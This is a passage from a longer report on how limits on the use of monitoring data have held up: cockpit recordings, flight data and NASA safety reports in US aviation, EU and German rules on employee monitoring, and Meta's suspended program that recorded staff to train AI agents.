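US airlines record what their pilots say in the cockpit and how they fly, and pilots also report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. Each system limits how its information can be used, and some of these limits have lasted for decades. They have held best against the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or take away their licences. They have held less well in court, and the FAA has no power over what airlines do with the cockpit recordings they hold.

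### What the law allows with a cockpit recording

A cockpit voice recorder captures conversation, radio calls and background sounds such as stall warnings, which help investigators work out what a crew knew and did before an accident. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest audio. After an accident, the recorder usually goes to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not bring cases against pilots. Section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the board from releasing any part of the recording to the public, though it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant.

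Congress first legislated on cockpit recordings in 1982 and rewrote the provision in 1990, after the release of embarrassing audio from Delta flight 1141. Before take-off in 1988, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits so that the conversation would be on the recorder if they crashed. The plane crashed moments later because they had not set the wing flaps properly. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the present ban on releasing cockpit audio to the publication of that recording.

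The FAA can obtain a recording from the NTSB, and it takes the recorder directly when the NTSB does not investigate. Its regulations forbid it to use the contents to fine a pilot or act against a licence. The FAA states in its rule lengthening the recordings, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), that nobody has reported it misusing a recording or passing one to unauthorised people. This is the agency's account of its own conduct, but the pilots' unions that objected to longer recordings would have had good reason to publicise a breach.

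Lawsuits are harder to exclude, because a recording may be the best evidence of why people died. Under section 1154 of the same title of the U.S. Code, a party normally cannot obtain a recording from the other side. A judge may order its release only after examining it in private and finding that the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then restrict it to that case and to people who need it, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. Prosecutors used this procedure in their case against Zacarias Moussaoui over the attacks of 11 September 2001. They planned to play the recording from Flight 93, one of the hijacked aircraft, and in the *Government's Motion for Protective Order Regarding Cockpit Voice Recorders* they asked the court to protect it.

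### Disclosure in a Canadian lawsuit

Canadian judges have more freedom to release a recording. The law makes cockpit recordings privileged, but a judge may order disclosure if the public interest in the administration of justice outweighs the importance of the privilege. The Supreme Court of Canada applied this test in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022).

In March 2015 an Air Canada flight with 138 people on board hit the ground short of the runway while landing in snow at Halifax. Twenty-five people went to hospital, and passengers sued the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and others for negligence. The manufacturer asked for the cockpit voice recording, which might help its defence if the crew proved to be at fault. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which held the recording, opposed the request. But a judge ordered the recording released to the parties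 on conditions, and an appeal court agreed, according to *Contents of Cockpit Voice Recorder Released in Class Action*, a note by the law firm WeirFoulds.

The Supreme Court upheld the order seven to two. The majority found that the judge had correctly identified pilot privacy and public safety as the purposes to weigh, according to *SCC upholds lower court decision, allows disclosure of cockpit recording* (Jerome, 2022). The dissenters found legal errors in the judge's ruling and would have let the safety board argue its case in private.

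The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations deplored the decision in a statement reproduced on the Norwegian aviation blog Grams luftfartsblogg (2022). The federation relied on Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, under which accident investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. But Annex 13 also lets a country release recordings if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations, which is close to what the Canadian courts did.

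In this case an independent holder defended the use limit up to the highest court and still lost, because the statute let a judge decide by weighing the interests involved. The American test is stricter, since a recording that is merely useful should stay secret. But a court applying that test would still order disclosure if the recording were the only evidence on a point that decided the case.

### Audio rebuilt from pictures

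The ban on publication failed in May 2026, although nobody at the NTSB had decided to release a recording. The board was investigating the November 2025 crash of UPS flight 2976 in Louisville, Kentucky, which killed 15 people. To try to identify a ringing noise on the cockpit recording, investigators made spectrograms, which are images of the frequencies in a sound, and the board published them with its other evidence. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested online that someone could turn the images back into audio. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and said he knew nothing about audio, told reporters he had done it in about ten minutes with AI tools. He did not post the result, but other people posted theirs.

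The NTSB's *Docket Status*, a notice on its website, described the results as approximations of the cockpit audio. The board took the public files of all its investigations offline while it looked for similar images. WNYC reported that the board had restored most of them by the end of May, but 41 remained under review. The board's chair asked social media platforms to remove the audio, but she could do nothing more about copies that others already had.

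Section 1114 mentions recordings and transcripts but not images of sound, and the board had treated the spectrograms as technical evidence. As with Swedish telephone metadata, new technology made a familiar type of record more revealing than the people who wrote the rules had assumed. Manley later regretted speculating in public, but he also thought the pilots sounded calmer and more professional in the audio than in the transcript. Publication can therefore help a crew's reputation, though the crew of flight 2976 had no say in it.

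### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights to find dangerous habits before they cause an accident. American airlines call this flight operational quality assurance. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance that remains in force, describes how a programme can work. A recorder on the aircraft stores sometimes more than 2,000 kinds of measurement, such as speed and height. The airline's safety office loads them into software that flags unusual events, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. A team from the airline and the pilots' union then checks whether each event is real and whether it matters.

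Most of the value of flight data comes from combining many flights. If every type of aircraft descends too steeply at one airport, the cause is probably the approach procedure there rather than the pilots. This kind of analysis does not require knowing who was flying, so the software hides anything that could identify the crew when it first processes the data.

The team sometimes needs to ask a crew what happened. For a limited period, one team member, called the gatekeeper, can link an event to the crew involved. The gatekeeper is typically a working airline captain whom the union has chosen. Nobody may contact a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement, and the gatekeeper normally contacts the pilot personally. A manager who wants to know which captain landed too fast therefore has to go through a fellow pilot who answers to the union.

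The data are not truly anonymous, because an airline with the flight number and date could look up the crew in its rosters. The protection depends on the airline keeping those details from managers and respecting the gatekeeper's refusals. The FAA presents the arrangement as one acceptable method and does not require it.

The limit on the FAA itself is firmer, and airlines and unions had to bargain for it. After a trial programme began in 1995, both told the FAA that they would stop taking part unless it wrote protection from enforcement into its regulations. In April 2000 Congress ordered the agency to propose such a rule. The FAA's first draft ruled out "punitive" use of the data but kept the right to use them for "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters, including a joint group of airline and pilot associations, said this exception destroyed the spirit of the programme and undermined the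 credibility of the rule. The FAA dropped the exception in its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001).

Section 13.401 of the US federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using data from an approved flight data programme in enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Protecting airlines as well as pilots helps explain why employers and unions were on the same side. The FAA receives only combined statistics, while the records of individual flights stay with the airline.

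The rule also addresses the risk that loosening a use limit will expose data already in the archive. If an airline neglects its programme, the FAA may withdraw its approval, but the airline loses protection only for data it collects afterwards. A new regulation could presumably remove protection from the earlier data too, but the FAA would have to propose it publicly and face the same associations again.

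The rule is weakened by not defining "deliberate". Pilots sometimes depart from a procedure on purpose because they think it is safer, and a strict official might call that a deliberate violation. The FAA can also act on evidence from elsewhere. If the statistics show a problem at a certain airport, it can send inspectors there and punish the violations they see. This makes the promise easier to keep, because the FAA gives up only one source of evidence.

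Participation has grown since the FAA adopted the rule. Twelve airlines had programmes in 2001, and by 2026 the FAA counted 57 participants and expected 12 more, according to PolicyRisk's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light*. The union now defends the FAA's role. Jangelis (2026), writing for the Air Line Pilots Association, told the agency that its approval of each airline's plan helps build pilots' trust and that no other government body could do the job.

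### Reports to NASA

Flight data can show that an aircraft descended too fast, but often only the pilot can explain why. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that people would not trust an agency that also enforces the rules. The article adds that the idea met with scepticism at first.

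At least two analysts review each report to identify the hazard, and they alert the FAA or another organisation if the matter is urgent. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter before the report enters its database. About 7% of reports appear in the publicly searchable version, according to AOPA.

The FAA has promised not to use the reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action. The promise is in section 91.25 of its regulations, which the training company Angle of Attack reproduces in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. If the promise didn't cover derived information, the FAA could use a report as a tip and then collect the same facts from another source. The programme excludes accidents and criminal offences, so a pilot who confessed to a crime would have no protection. Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, since filing can sometimes give them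 immunity from FAA enforcement.

NASA has received more than two million reports, including over 106,000 in 2023, and states that the system has never breached a reporter's identity. If NASA would have learned of every breach, zero breaches in two million reports implies with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5 per million. Some leaks could have gone unnoticed, such as an analyst telling a friend who did nothing with the information. But a pilot the FAA punished because of a report would know it and have strong reason to complain, so NASA could hardly have hidden this kind of breach, which is the one pilots fear most.

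Removing names also protects old reports. A later court order or new law would recover little from the archive, because NASA cannot disclose names it no longer has. Pilots are exposed only between the time a report arrives and the time NASA removes the name, when they have to rely on NASA's staff and procedures.

### Airlines, longer recordings and cameras

The FAA's good record with cockpit recordings is not evidence of how employers use them. When the agency finishes an investigation, it returns the recorder to its owner, normally the airline. The FAA says it does not regulate what the owner does with the contents, and it tells pilots who worry about this to raise it with the airlines. A pilot's protection against discipline therefore depends largely on the airline's policy and on what the union has negotiated.

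The amount of cockpit sound at stake is growing. The first recorders, in the 1960s, held 30 minutes. The February 2026 rule raises the minimum from two hours to 25 for newly built aircraft. Congress had already required 25 hours on airliners built after May 2025, and airlines must refit their existing ones by May 2030.

Investigators had strong reasons to want longer recordings. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft. The plane had descended to 100 feet when it passed over the first. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had erased the crew's conversation. The NTSB has listed at least 28 events since 2003 in which a recorder overwrote what investigators needed.

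Of the 114 submissions on the rule, 37 raised privacy concerns. Several unions feared leaks, and one of them, the Independent Pilots Association, added that other countries were using recordings to prosecute crews. The Teamsters, which also represents pilots, warned that crews might censor themselves, which is dangerous in a job where they must speak up about each other's mistakes. Other commenters pointed out that investigators would now also hear recordings of earlier, unrelated flights.

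The FAA replied, correctly, that its duties stay the same however long the recording is. But the two-hour loop also limited retention, because it erased most of what a crew said on any working day before anyone could ask for it. A 25-hour recorder can keep the conversations of several crews, including people who had nothing to do with the event. If an airline chooses to listen or a court orders disclosure, more than twelve times as much audio is available as before.

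Until longer recorders are common, investigators depend partly on the people being recorded to preserve the recording. In July 2026 the FAA issued an alert advising crews and mechanics to cut the recorder's power after a reportable event (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*). The alert followed the loss of the recording from Alaska Airlines flight 1282. Crews who expect fair treatment are more likely to follow the advice than crews who expect punishment, though their cooperation matters less with a 25-hour recorder.

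Some people in aviation also want cameras in the cockpit. Pilots strongly oppose the cameras because the footage might become public, Grams luftfartsblogg reports. The US Congress extended the publication ban to cockpit video in 2000, but widened the exceptions in 2018. The NTSB must now publish any still image it considers relevant from a video recorder, after protecting details that readily identify a person. Pilots who are told that the law will keep cockpit video private can point out that Congress has already loosened it once.

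Train crews have nearly the same protection. Section 1114 forbids the NTSB from releasing voice or video recordings of train drivers, with the same exceptions for transcripts and still images. The limit again binds the NTSB but not the railway company that employs the crew.

### Why the limits on the regulator lasted

By the earlier inequality, the FAA has little reason to use a NASA report against a pilot. It would gain one enforcement case and might lose a large share of the reports that arrive each year. Such use would probably be discovered, because the pilot would see the evidence and the union could warn other pilots. Pilots could then impose the loss without a court by no longer reporting.

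The threat to stop cooperating is strongest where the data depend on cooperation. It clearly worked in 2000, when airlines and unions could end the flight data programmes by leaving them. Cockpit recorders are compulsory, so pilots can only say less or neglect to save a recording. That may be one reason unions won the argument over flight data but could not prevent 25-hour recordings.

Pilots are also unusually well organised. The Air Line Pilots Association represents more than 80,000 pilots at 42 airlines in the United States and Canada. It can study technical rules that few individual pilots would read, and unions also help run the monitoring through the gatekeepers. When auditors missed the FBI's filter, the Americans whose messages it displayed had no representative with access to the system.

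Keeping safety reports with an organisation that does not punish pilots removes much of the temptation to misuse them. The FAA would need NASA's help to misuse a report, and NASA would damage its own programme by helping. The separation is weaker for flight data, because the gatekeeper works for the airline, whose managers might want the pilot's name. It is weakest for cockpit recordings that an airline holds itself.

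The exceptions for crime probably helped too, because they prevent supporters of police access from arguing, as they did in Singapore and Germany, that grave crimes justify it. The FAA can keep its promises to pilots without protecting a saboteur, and honest pilots lose little from the exceptions as long as officials do not stretch them to cover ordinary mistakes.

Few other monitored people can cut off the supply of data. Licence plate cameras photograph drivers whether or not they consent, and people who owe tax cannot lawfully stop filing returns. Independent holders of the data are also rare at work, where the employer usually keeps the records and decides on discipline. Organised workforces are more common, and in some European countries works councils, which represent a firm's employees, have a legal say over monitoring. But few workers have a representative who can refuse to tell the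 employer whose record it is looking at.

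## Workplace monitoring under European law

European Union law limits how employers can use records of their employees' work, and employers cannot remove those limits. Purpose limitation covers these records like any other personal data, regulators can fine employers who ignore it, and in Germany elected works councils can negotiate further limits. But the largest penalties came years after the monitoring began, and they were mainly for recording too much or keeping the records too long. Employees have the least protection when the employer already holds a recording that seems to prove deliberate misconduct. Germany's highest labour court generally lets the employer use such a recording to defend a dismissal, even if the monitoring broke data-protection law.

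### H&M's notes on private lives

From at least 2014, managers at an H&M service centre in Nuremberg kept notes on their employees' private lives. The case concerned several hundred people, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020). Supervisors learned the details in one-to-one talks and casual conversation. The notes covered illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs as well as trivial matters. Associated Press (2020) reported that up to 50 managers could read them on a network drive, and that the company used them to build profiles for decisions about people's jobs.

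An H&M employee who told a supervisor about a family problem, perhaps hoping for flexible shifts, would probably never have found out if a manager later used a note of the conversation in a promotion decision. The company's records of such conversations came to light only because of a system error in October 2019, as IAPP's *Hamburg DPA issues 35.3M euro fine over employee monitoring* explains. Everyone at the company could open them for several hours, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Fine issued against H&M for data protection violations* (2020).

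The Hamburg data-protection commissioner fined the H&M subsidiary €35.3 million in October 2020. The commissioner had jurisdiction because the subsidiary has its registered office in Hamburg. H&M admitted shortcomings, paid the affected employees and set up a new compliance programme. Another law firm's note, K&L Gates' *Hamburg Data Protection Supervisory Authority Issues Record Breaking 35 Million Fine* (2020), suggests that these steps reduced the fine, which it put at probably less than 1% of H&M's global turnover. The commissioner still considered the amount high enough to deter other companies.

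### Scanners in Amazon's French warehouses

Amazon's French warehouse workers carry scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack. Software turns the scans into measures of each worker's quality of work, productivity and inactivity. Amazon used these measures to manage stock and orders in real time, and also to plan work, train staff and assess each worker every week. The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, investigated after press reports and also received complaints from employees. It fined the company €32 million in December 2023 and set out its reasons in *Employee monitoring* (2024).

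The CNIL found three of the indicators unlawful. One, called "Stow Machine Gun", flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded when a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more, and the third recorded inactivity of between one and ten minutes. In the CNIL's view, workers might have to justify every pause.

It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and indicators for 31 days. A supervisor who wants to help a struggling worker can use live data, and weekly summaries are enough for appraisals and training. Neither task requires a month of detailed records on everyone.

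Amazon called the findings "factually incorrect" and appealed, as Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* reported. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court found that the speed indicator helped to find misplaced goods and did not force anyone to work faster, and that the ten-minute indicator ignored short pauses. The court described the third indicator as covering only the time just before and after scheduled breaks, a much narrower description than the CNIL's. If the court was right, the indicator shows who comes back late from lunch, but on the CNIL's account it could also record a toilet visit.

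The court agreed with the CNIL about the 31-day retention period and called the breach serious negligence. Neither objected in principle to Amazon using scanner data to appraise workers. The parts of the decision that survived the appeal therefore restrict how much detail Amazon may keep and for how long, but barely restrict what it may use the data for. Purpose limitation does little to constrain an employer that openly includes appraisal among its purposes.

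A smaller finding, which Amazon did not contest, was that several people shared one account, with a weak password, for its security camera software. An audit log is of little use when people share an account, because it cannot show which of them looked at the footage.

### Whether the fines deter

The original fine was about 3% of the French subsidiary's 2021 turnover, according to *Surveillance des salariés* (2024), from the government information site Vie publique. The reduced fine is therefore about 1.4%. The GDPR allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover for such breaches. The appeal ended six years after the CNIL's inspections in November 2019.

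Suppose the unlawful part of the monitoring was worth €500 a year for each of 5,000 workers. Over six years Amazon would have gained €15 million, exactly what it had to pay, so the fine would not have deterred even a company that was certain to be caught. The real gain was probably smaller, because the only practice still unlawful after the appeal was storing a month of detailed data when summaries would have been enough. A €15 million fine may well be enough to deter that practice.

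Most employers face much smaller fines. In June 2026 H&M's was still the second largest of 213 in the employment sector, according to the GDPR penalty database Enforcement Tracker (*H&M Hennes & Mauritz Online Shop A.B. & Co. KG*). Large fines can also be overturned on appeal, so a company with good lawyers can reasonably discount the headline figure. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine from 2021 over Amazon's use of customers' data for advertising, and told the regulator to reassess the case (Reuters, *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*, 2026).

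The H&M and Amazon cases came to light partly by luck. A computer error exposed H&M, and journalists drew attention to Amazon. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* reports that the regulator sanctioned 16 organisations over video surveillance of staff in 2025. One reason may be that employees can see a camera and complain about it, but cannot see a manager opening a file. European rules may still influence companies that regulators never fine, and Meta decided not to record its European staff at all.

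### What a German works council can block

A German works council can act before monitoring starts. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use a technical device designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, so an employer cannot avoid the rule by saying it wants the device for something else. If the employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

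The works council has no permanent veto, because a conciliation committee decides if the council and the employer cannot agree. The committee has a neutral chair and equal numbers of members from each side, and its decision takes the place of an agreement. *Krankheitsbedingte Kündigung und Angebot eines bEM* (2022), a page from the magazine Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht, describes an employer with 388 staff that wanted cameras after thieves had taken spirits worth more than €50,000. Talks with the works council failed, and the committee allowed cameras inside and outside the building to protect the employer's property. A court decision published by Omnilex (2012) records that a committee imposed an entire works agreement on the use and extension of video surveillance in a casino.

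A works agreement binds the employer and applies directly to the employees it covers. It can keep cameras out of certain rooms, set a date for deleting the data, or forbid managers from using it to compare people's performance. The employer cannot change the agreement alone while it is in force, which makes it much firmer on paper than a company policy. The works council also has members inside the building who may notice a breach, which a regulator does not.

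### The skipped shift

In *Offene Videoüberwachung* ("open video surveillance", 2023), Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, considered how such an agreement applies to evidence of fraud. A foundry worker had signed up for an overtime shift on 2 June 2018, and his staff card registered him as present when he came in through the turnstile. Acting on an anonymous tip, his employer later looked at recordings from a clearly visible camera at the gate. The employer said the recordings showed him leaving before the shift began, and dismissed him in October 2019 for trying to collect pay for work he had not done. He insisted that he had worked.

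The lower courts sided with the worker. In a colleague's parallel case, the regional labour court held that staff were entitled to expect the employer to look only at footage less than 96 hours old, but the employer had first opened the recordings more than a year later. The court also thought gate cameras were generally unsuitable for checking working hours, according to its headnotes in the law journal Betriebs-Berater (2022).

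The Bundesarbeitsgericht overturned this. A judge who watches a recording is processing personal data, so the GDPR applies to the court as well as to the employer. But the GDPR lets national law permit new uses of personal data for court proceedings and the enforcement of civil claims, and the court held that German procedural law qualifies. Even if the employer had collected or kept the footage unlawfully, that alone would not rule out using it, because the GDPR's duty to delete unlawfully processed data has an exception for data needed for a legal claim.

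German courts exclude evidence only if using it would itself violate a person's fundamental rights. The court reasoned that the worker knew about the camera and, if the accusation was true, had freely chosen to cheat in front of it. It summed up its view as "Datenschutz ist kein Tatenschutz", meaning that data protection does not protect misdeeds. It would consider excluding footage from toilets or changing rooms, or from constant surveillance that left employees nowhere to retreat, but a few seconds of footage at a gate fell far short of that.

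More surprisingly, the court found that the purpose had not changed. It reasoned that the camera and the lawsuit both served to protect the employer's legitimate interests and, if necessary, to enforce its claims. Almost anything an employer wants to do with a recording fits that description. The Article 29 Working Party had reached the opposite result in its hypothetical example of a receptionist. That example did not involve suspected fraud or a court case, but it defined the camera's purpose by what the sign told people. Defining the purpose that way allows purpose limitation to restrict how an employer uses the recordings.

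### What the works agreement was worth

The works agreement in the case covered the card readers at the gates, not the cameras. According to the regional court, the employer had agreed in a 2007 clause not to analyse individuals' attendance data. The regional court had concluded that the employer could not rely on the card data either.

The Federal Labour Court held that even if the clause meant this, it could not keep the data out of court. Only the legislature can decide what evidence courts consider, so an employer and a works council cannot settle this by agreement. Employers in Germany also have a right to dismiss someone immediately for a serious reason, and they cannot sign away that right or make it much harder to use. The court suspected that a complete ban on using evidence of deliberate wrongdoing might also breach EU law, but did not decide the point. It sent the dispute over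 the dismissal back to the regional court, and in February 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint.

The court had said that the result might be different if an employer had lulled a worker into believing that it would not record deliberate misconduct. It held that the 2007 clause, which explicitly promised not to analyse anyone's data, could not have created such a belief about cheating on working time, because no one could legitimately expect protection for that. The promise looks like a good example of what the court had described, so it is hard to see what wording would have been enough.

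Works agreements still have some force. The court did not decide whether an employer can make a binding promise to the works council not to use what it learns, and a council that hears of a forbidden analysis in time can still try to stop it. The ruling also covers only deliberate breaches of duty that the employer recorded openly. A clause against ranking staff by speed is more likely to hold, because slow work is not usually a deliberate breach. But once an employer has searched the data and found apparent fraud, the council can no longer keep the result out of court by citing the agreement or by showing that the employer installed the cameras without consulting it.

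A works council should therefore bargain for automatic deletion and for someone to check that it happens. If the foundry's system had erased its footage after 96 hours, there would have been nothing to show a judge a year later. A promise to delete footage is no better than a promise not to look at it, because the court also accepted old footage.

### The employer's side

Employers have a good argument in cases like this one. Someone who claims pay for a shift he skipped is stealing from the firm and often leaves colleagues to do his work. A recording is usually better evidence than an anonymous tip or the memory of a co-worker who has to keep working with the accused. It can also clear an innocent employee. If the court refused to look at the recording, it might have to order the firm to keep employing someone who both sides could see had cheated. The court also doubted that a works council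 would mean to protect such a person, because the law requires it to cooperate with the employer for the good of both the business and the staff.

Nobody knows who cheated until someone has looked at the recordings, which also show everyone who did not. The court answered that an employer who produces irrelevant footage loses the case and may owe the employee compensation. That deters employers from bringing irrelevant footage to court, but not from searching the recordings. A manager can search a month of recordings, use any evidence of cheating, and keep quiet if there is none.

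The court was willing to consider excluding evidence from seriously intrusive surveillance, but only if damages and fines were wholly inadequate sanctions. The record of fines gives some reason to doubt that they are adequate. When an employer relies on a recording in court, the breach is easy to detect, but a regulator may never pursue it, and the employer has already got what it wanted. Excluding the evidence would remove the benefit of the breach, *B* in the earlier inequality, but it would sometimes let a dishonest employee win.

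### Telephone records in a disciplinary case

Ten weeks later, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a much stricter view of a different kind of record. Lithuania's Prosecutor General's Office had dismissed a prosecutor accused of passing information about an investigation to a suspect and the suspect's lawyer. Part of the evidence came from telecommunications data that authorities had obtained to fight serious crime. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked whether the office could reuse that data in a disciplinary inquiry, and the EU court ruled in *Case C‑162/22* (2023) that it could not.

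The judgment belongs to a series of rulings on data retention (Ferri, 2023, *Can data collected to combat serious crime be used in subsequent administrative*). In those rulings the court ranks the reasons a state may require telecoms companies to keep customers' data, with national security first and serious crime second. Authorities may reuse the data only for an aim at least as important as the one that justified access. The court accepted that fighting corruption in public office is important, but it ranked administrative inquiries into misconduct below the fight against serious crime. According to its press release, *The Directive on privacy and electronic communications precludes the use* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), the relevant exception covers only criminal prosecutions.

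This test is stricter than the GDPR's compatibility test, because a holder cannot satisfy it by describing its purposes broadly. It also rests on EU law, which overrides national statutes, so a national parliament cannot repeal it the way Germany's could repeal the bar on toll data. The drawback is that a state may hold evidence against a corrupt official and be unable to use it to discipline him.

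The ruling concerns data that the state makes telecoms companies keep about their customers, most of whom are not suspected of anything. It does not help the foundry worker, who walked past a camera he could see on his employer's land. That difference justifies somewhat stricter rules for the telecoms data. But an employee who must pass the camera to earn a living does not have much more choice than a telephone customer, and the German court gave this little weight.

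### Banning the processing itself

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 relies less on weighing competing interests. It protects people who find work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. A platform's automated monitoring and decision systems may not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or on private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives. They may collect data only while the person is working or offering to work. The directive also forbids platforms to use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union, or to infer details such as health, ethnic origin, migration status or political opinions.

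Some of these rules limit what data can be collected, and the others forbid particular kinds of analysis. A platform cannot avoid them by arguing that a new purpose is compatible with the original one. They would cover much of what H&M's managers wrote down if a platform's software had gathered it, but they do not apply to ordinary employers such as H&M.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to judge how well the bans work. Couriers will still find it hard to tell whether an app keeps tracking them after they log off. The directive requires platforms to tell workers what their automated systems monitor, but a platform that breaks the ban is unlikely to disclose that.

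## Recording staff who work with AI agents

In April 2026 Meta began recording its American employees' work. The employees had no works council or GDPR to protect them, only the company's promise to use the recordings solely to train AI agents. Two months later Meta found that anyone in the company, including managers, could open the data, and it suspended the programme. No manager is known to have used the recordings to judge anyone. Employers can also learn a great deal about their staff without a special recording programme, because the ordinary logs of AI agents show how people work with the agents. Some companies already use figures on AI use in appraisals.

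### What Meta promised

Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI) was software on US staff's work computers that captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to build agents that could do office work on their own, and its models still struggled with simple tasks such as using dropdown menus, according to Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal memos. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and learn from the times people felt the need to step in.

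Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. Fox News reported that Meta also said managers had no access to the data. Landymore wrote in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* that Bosworth had assured staff Meta would keep the data "tightly controlled".

That same week Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Staff had good reason to want a promise about appraisals, since a detailed record of everyone's work could help a company decide whom to keep. But the promise didn't help employees who objected to the stated purpose, because even if Meta kept its word, the agents it trained might replace the people it had recorded.

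Little outside Meta bound it to its promise, and the company held the data and could change the rule it had written. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law does not limit the surveillance of workers and that state laws at most require employers to inform them in broad terms.

### From launch to suspension

A pop-up asked each employee to enable the tool, according to Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'*, but when someone asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". The tool could record Gmail, and he suggested that anyone with concerns might prefer not to check personal email at work. He also said the project had passed a privacy review of "the usual kind", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

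heise reported in *After protests* that some employees kept ignoring the pop-up and others found ways to disable the program in their device settings. Opponents handed out flyers at several American offices and started a petition. Quartz reported that more than 1,500 people had signed it by the time of the suspension, and later reports put the number above 1,800.

The tool also collected more than Meta had first described. It drew on over 200 apps and websites, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), another Reuters report. Some employees complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days. Meta had not installed the tool on European employees' computers, but told staff it would capture any email or direct message they sent to a US colleague who had it. A spokesman said the focus was on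 how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens.

One employee examined the tool's log files using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing security software, giving the tool access to changes in employees' code, the web addresses they visited and whatever they copied and pasted, and that it stored this data unencrypted. Colleagues repeated the analysis and got the same results. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the details, and her post later disappeared from the internal forum.

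Purpose limitation came back into the dispute because the tool had captured messages from Europe. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued that people had written those messages to do their jobs, and that putting them into an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish data-protection regulator that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". That describes what Meta wanted from the tool, but the data still included the European messages.

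Meta also told staff that it would separate the data from employees' identities, so nobody could look up or delete one person's records. If this had worked, it would have supported the promise about appraisals better than a policy could, because managers would not have known whose records they were seeing. It would also have prevented European employees from having their messages deleted, which may be their right under the GDPR. But removing the name from a chat message does not make it anonymous if the writer mentions details such as a project, a boss or a child's illness.

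Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the programme at a staff meeting in May. According to Turner's *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool*, he said that no humans were reviewing the data, that Meta stripped out content as far as possible, and that it used nothing for "surveillance or performance tracking". He also said Meta wanted to record its own staff because they were much more intelligent on average than the people it could hire through contractors.

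Meta made some concessions at the start of June. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. People who handled sensitive material or had trouble with bandwidth could apply for an exemption, but there was still no general opt-out. The company also said that the tool would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, and that strict controls let only a few engineers see the raw data.

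On 18 June Meta discovered that the controls had failed. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to a Meta engineer, anyone inside the company had been able to open databases containing MCI data. Stephane Kasriel, the vice president who had announced the concessions, said his team dealt with the problem within four hours. But the first fix did not hold, and Meta had to restrict access further.

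Meta suspended the programme on Monday 22 June. An internal document listed "full prompts and transcriptions", private conversations, and "people & performance data" among the exposed material. The company rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most serious) to 5. An error in Meta's own permissions caused the exposure, and no outside attacker was involved, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). The tool was still recording some employees that afternoon, after the announcement. Bosworth admitted that the programme as built had not met the standards set in its privacy review.

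The programme was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said it had not cancelled MCI and that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Meta had not explained how it used the data it already had, or whether it had trained any model on them.

### Whether Meta broke its promise

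Meta said on the day of the suspension that it had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed" by employees. If that is right, the company may have kept its promise not to use the recordings in appraisals. But its access controls failed, so managers could have read the transcripts, along with everyone else.

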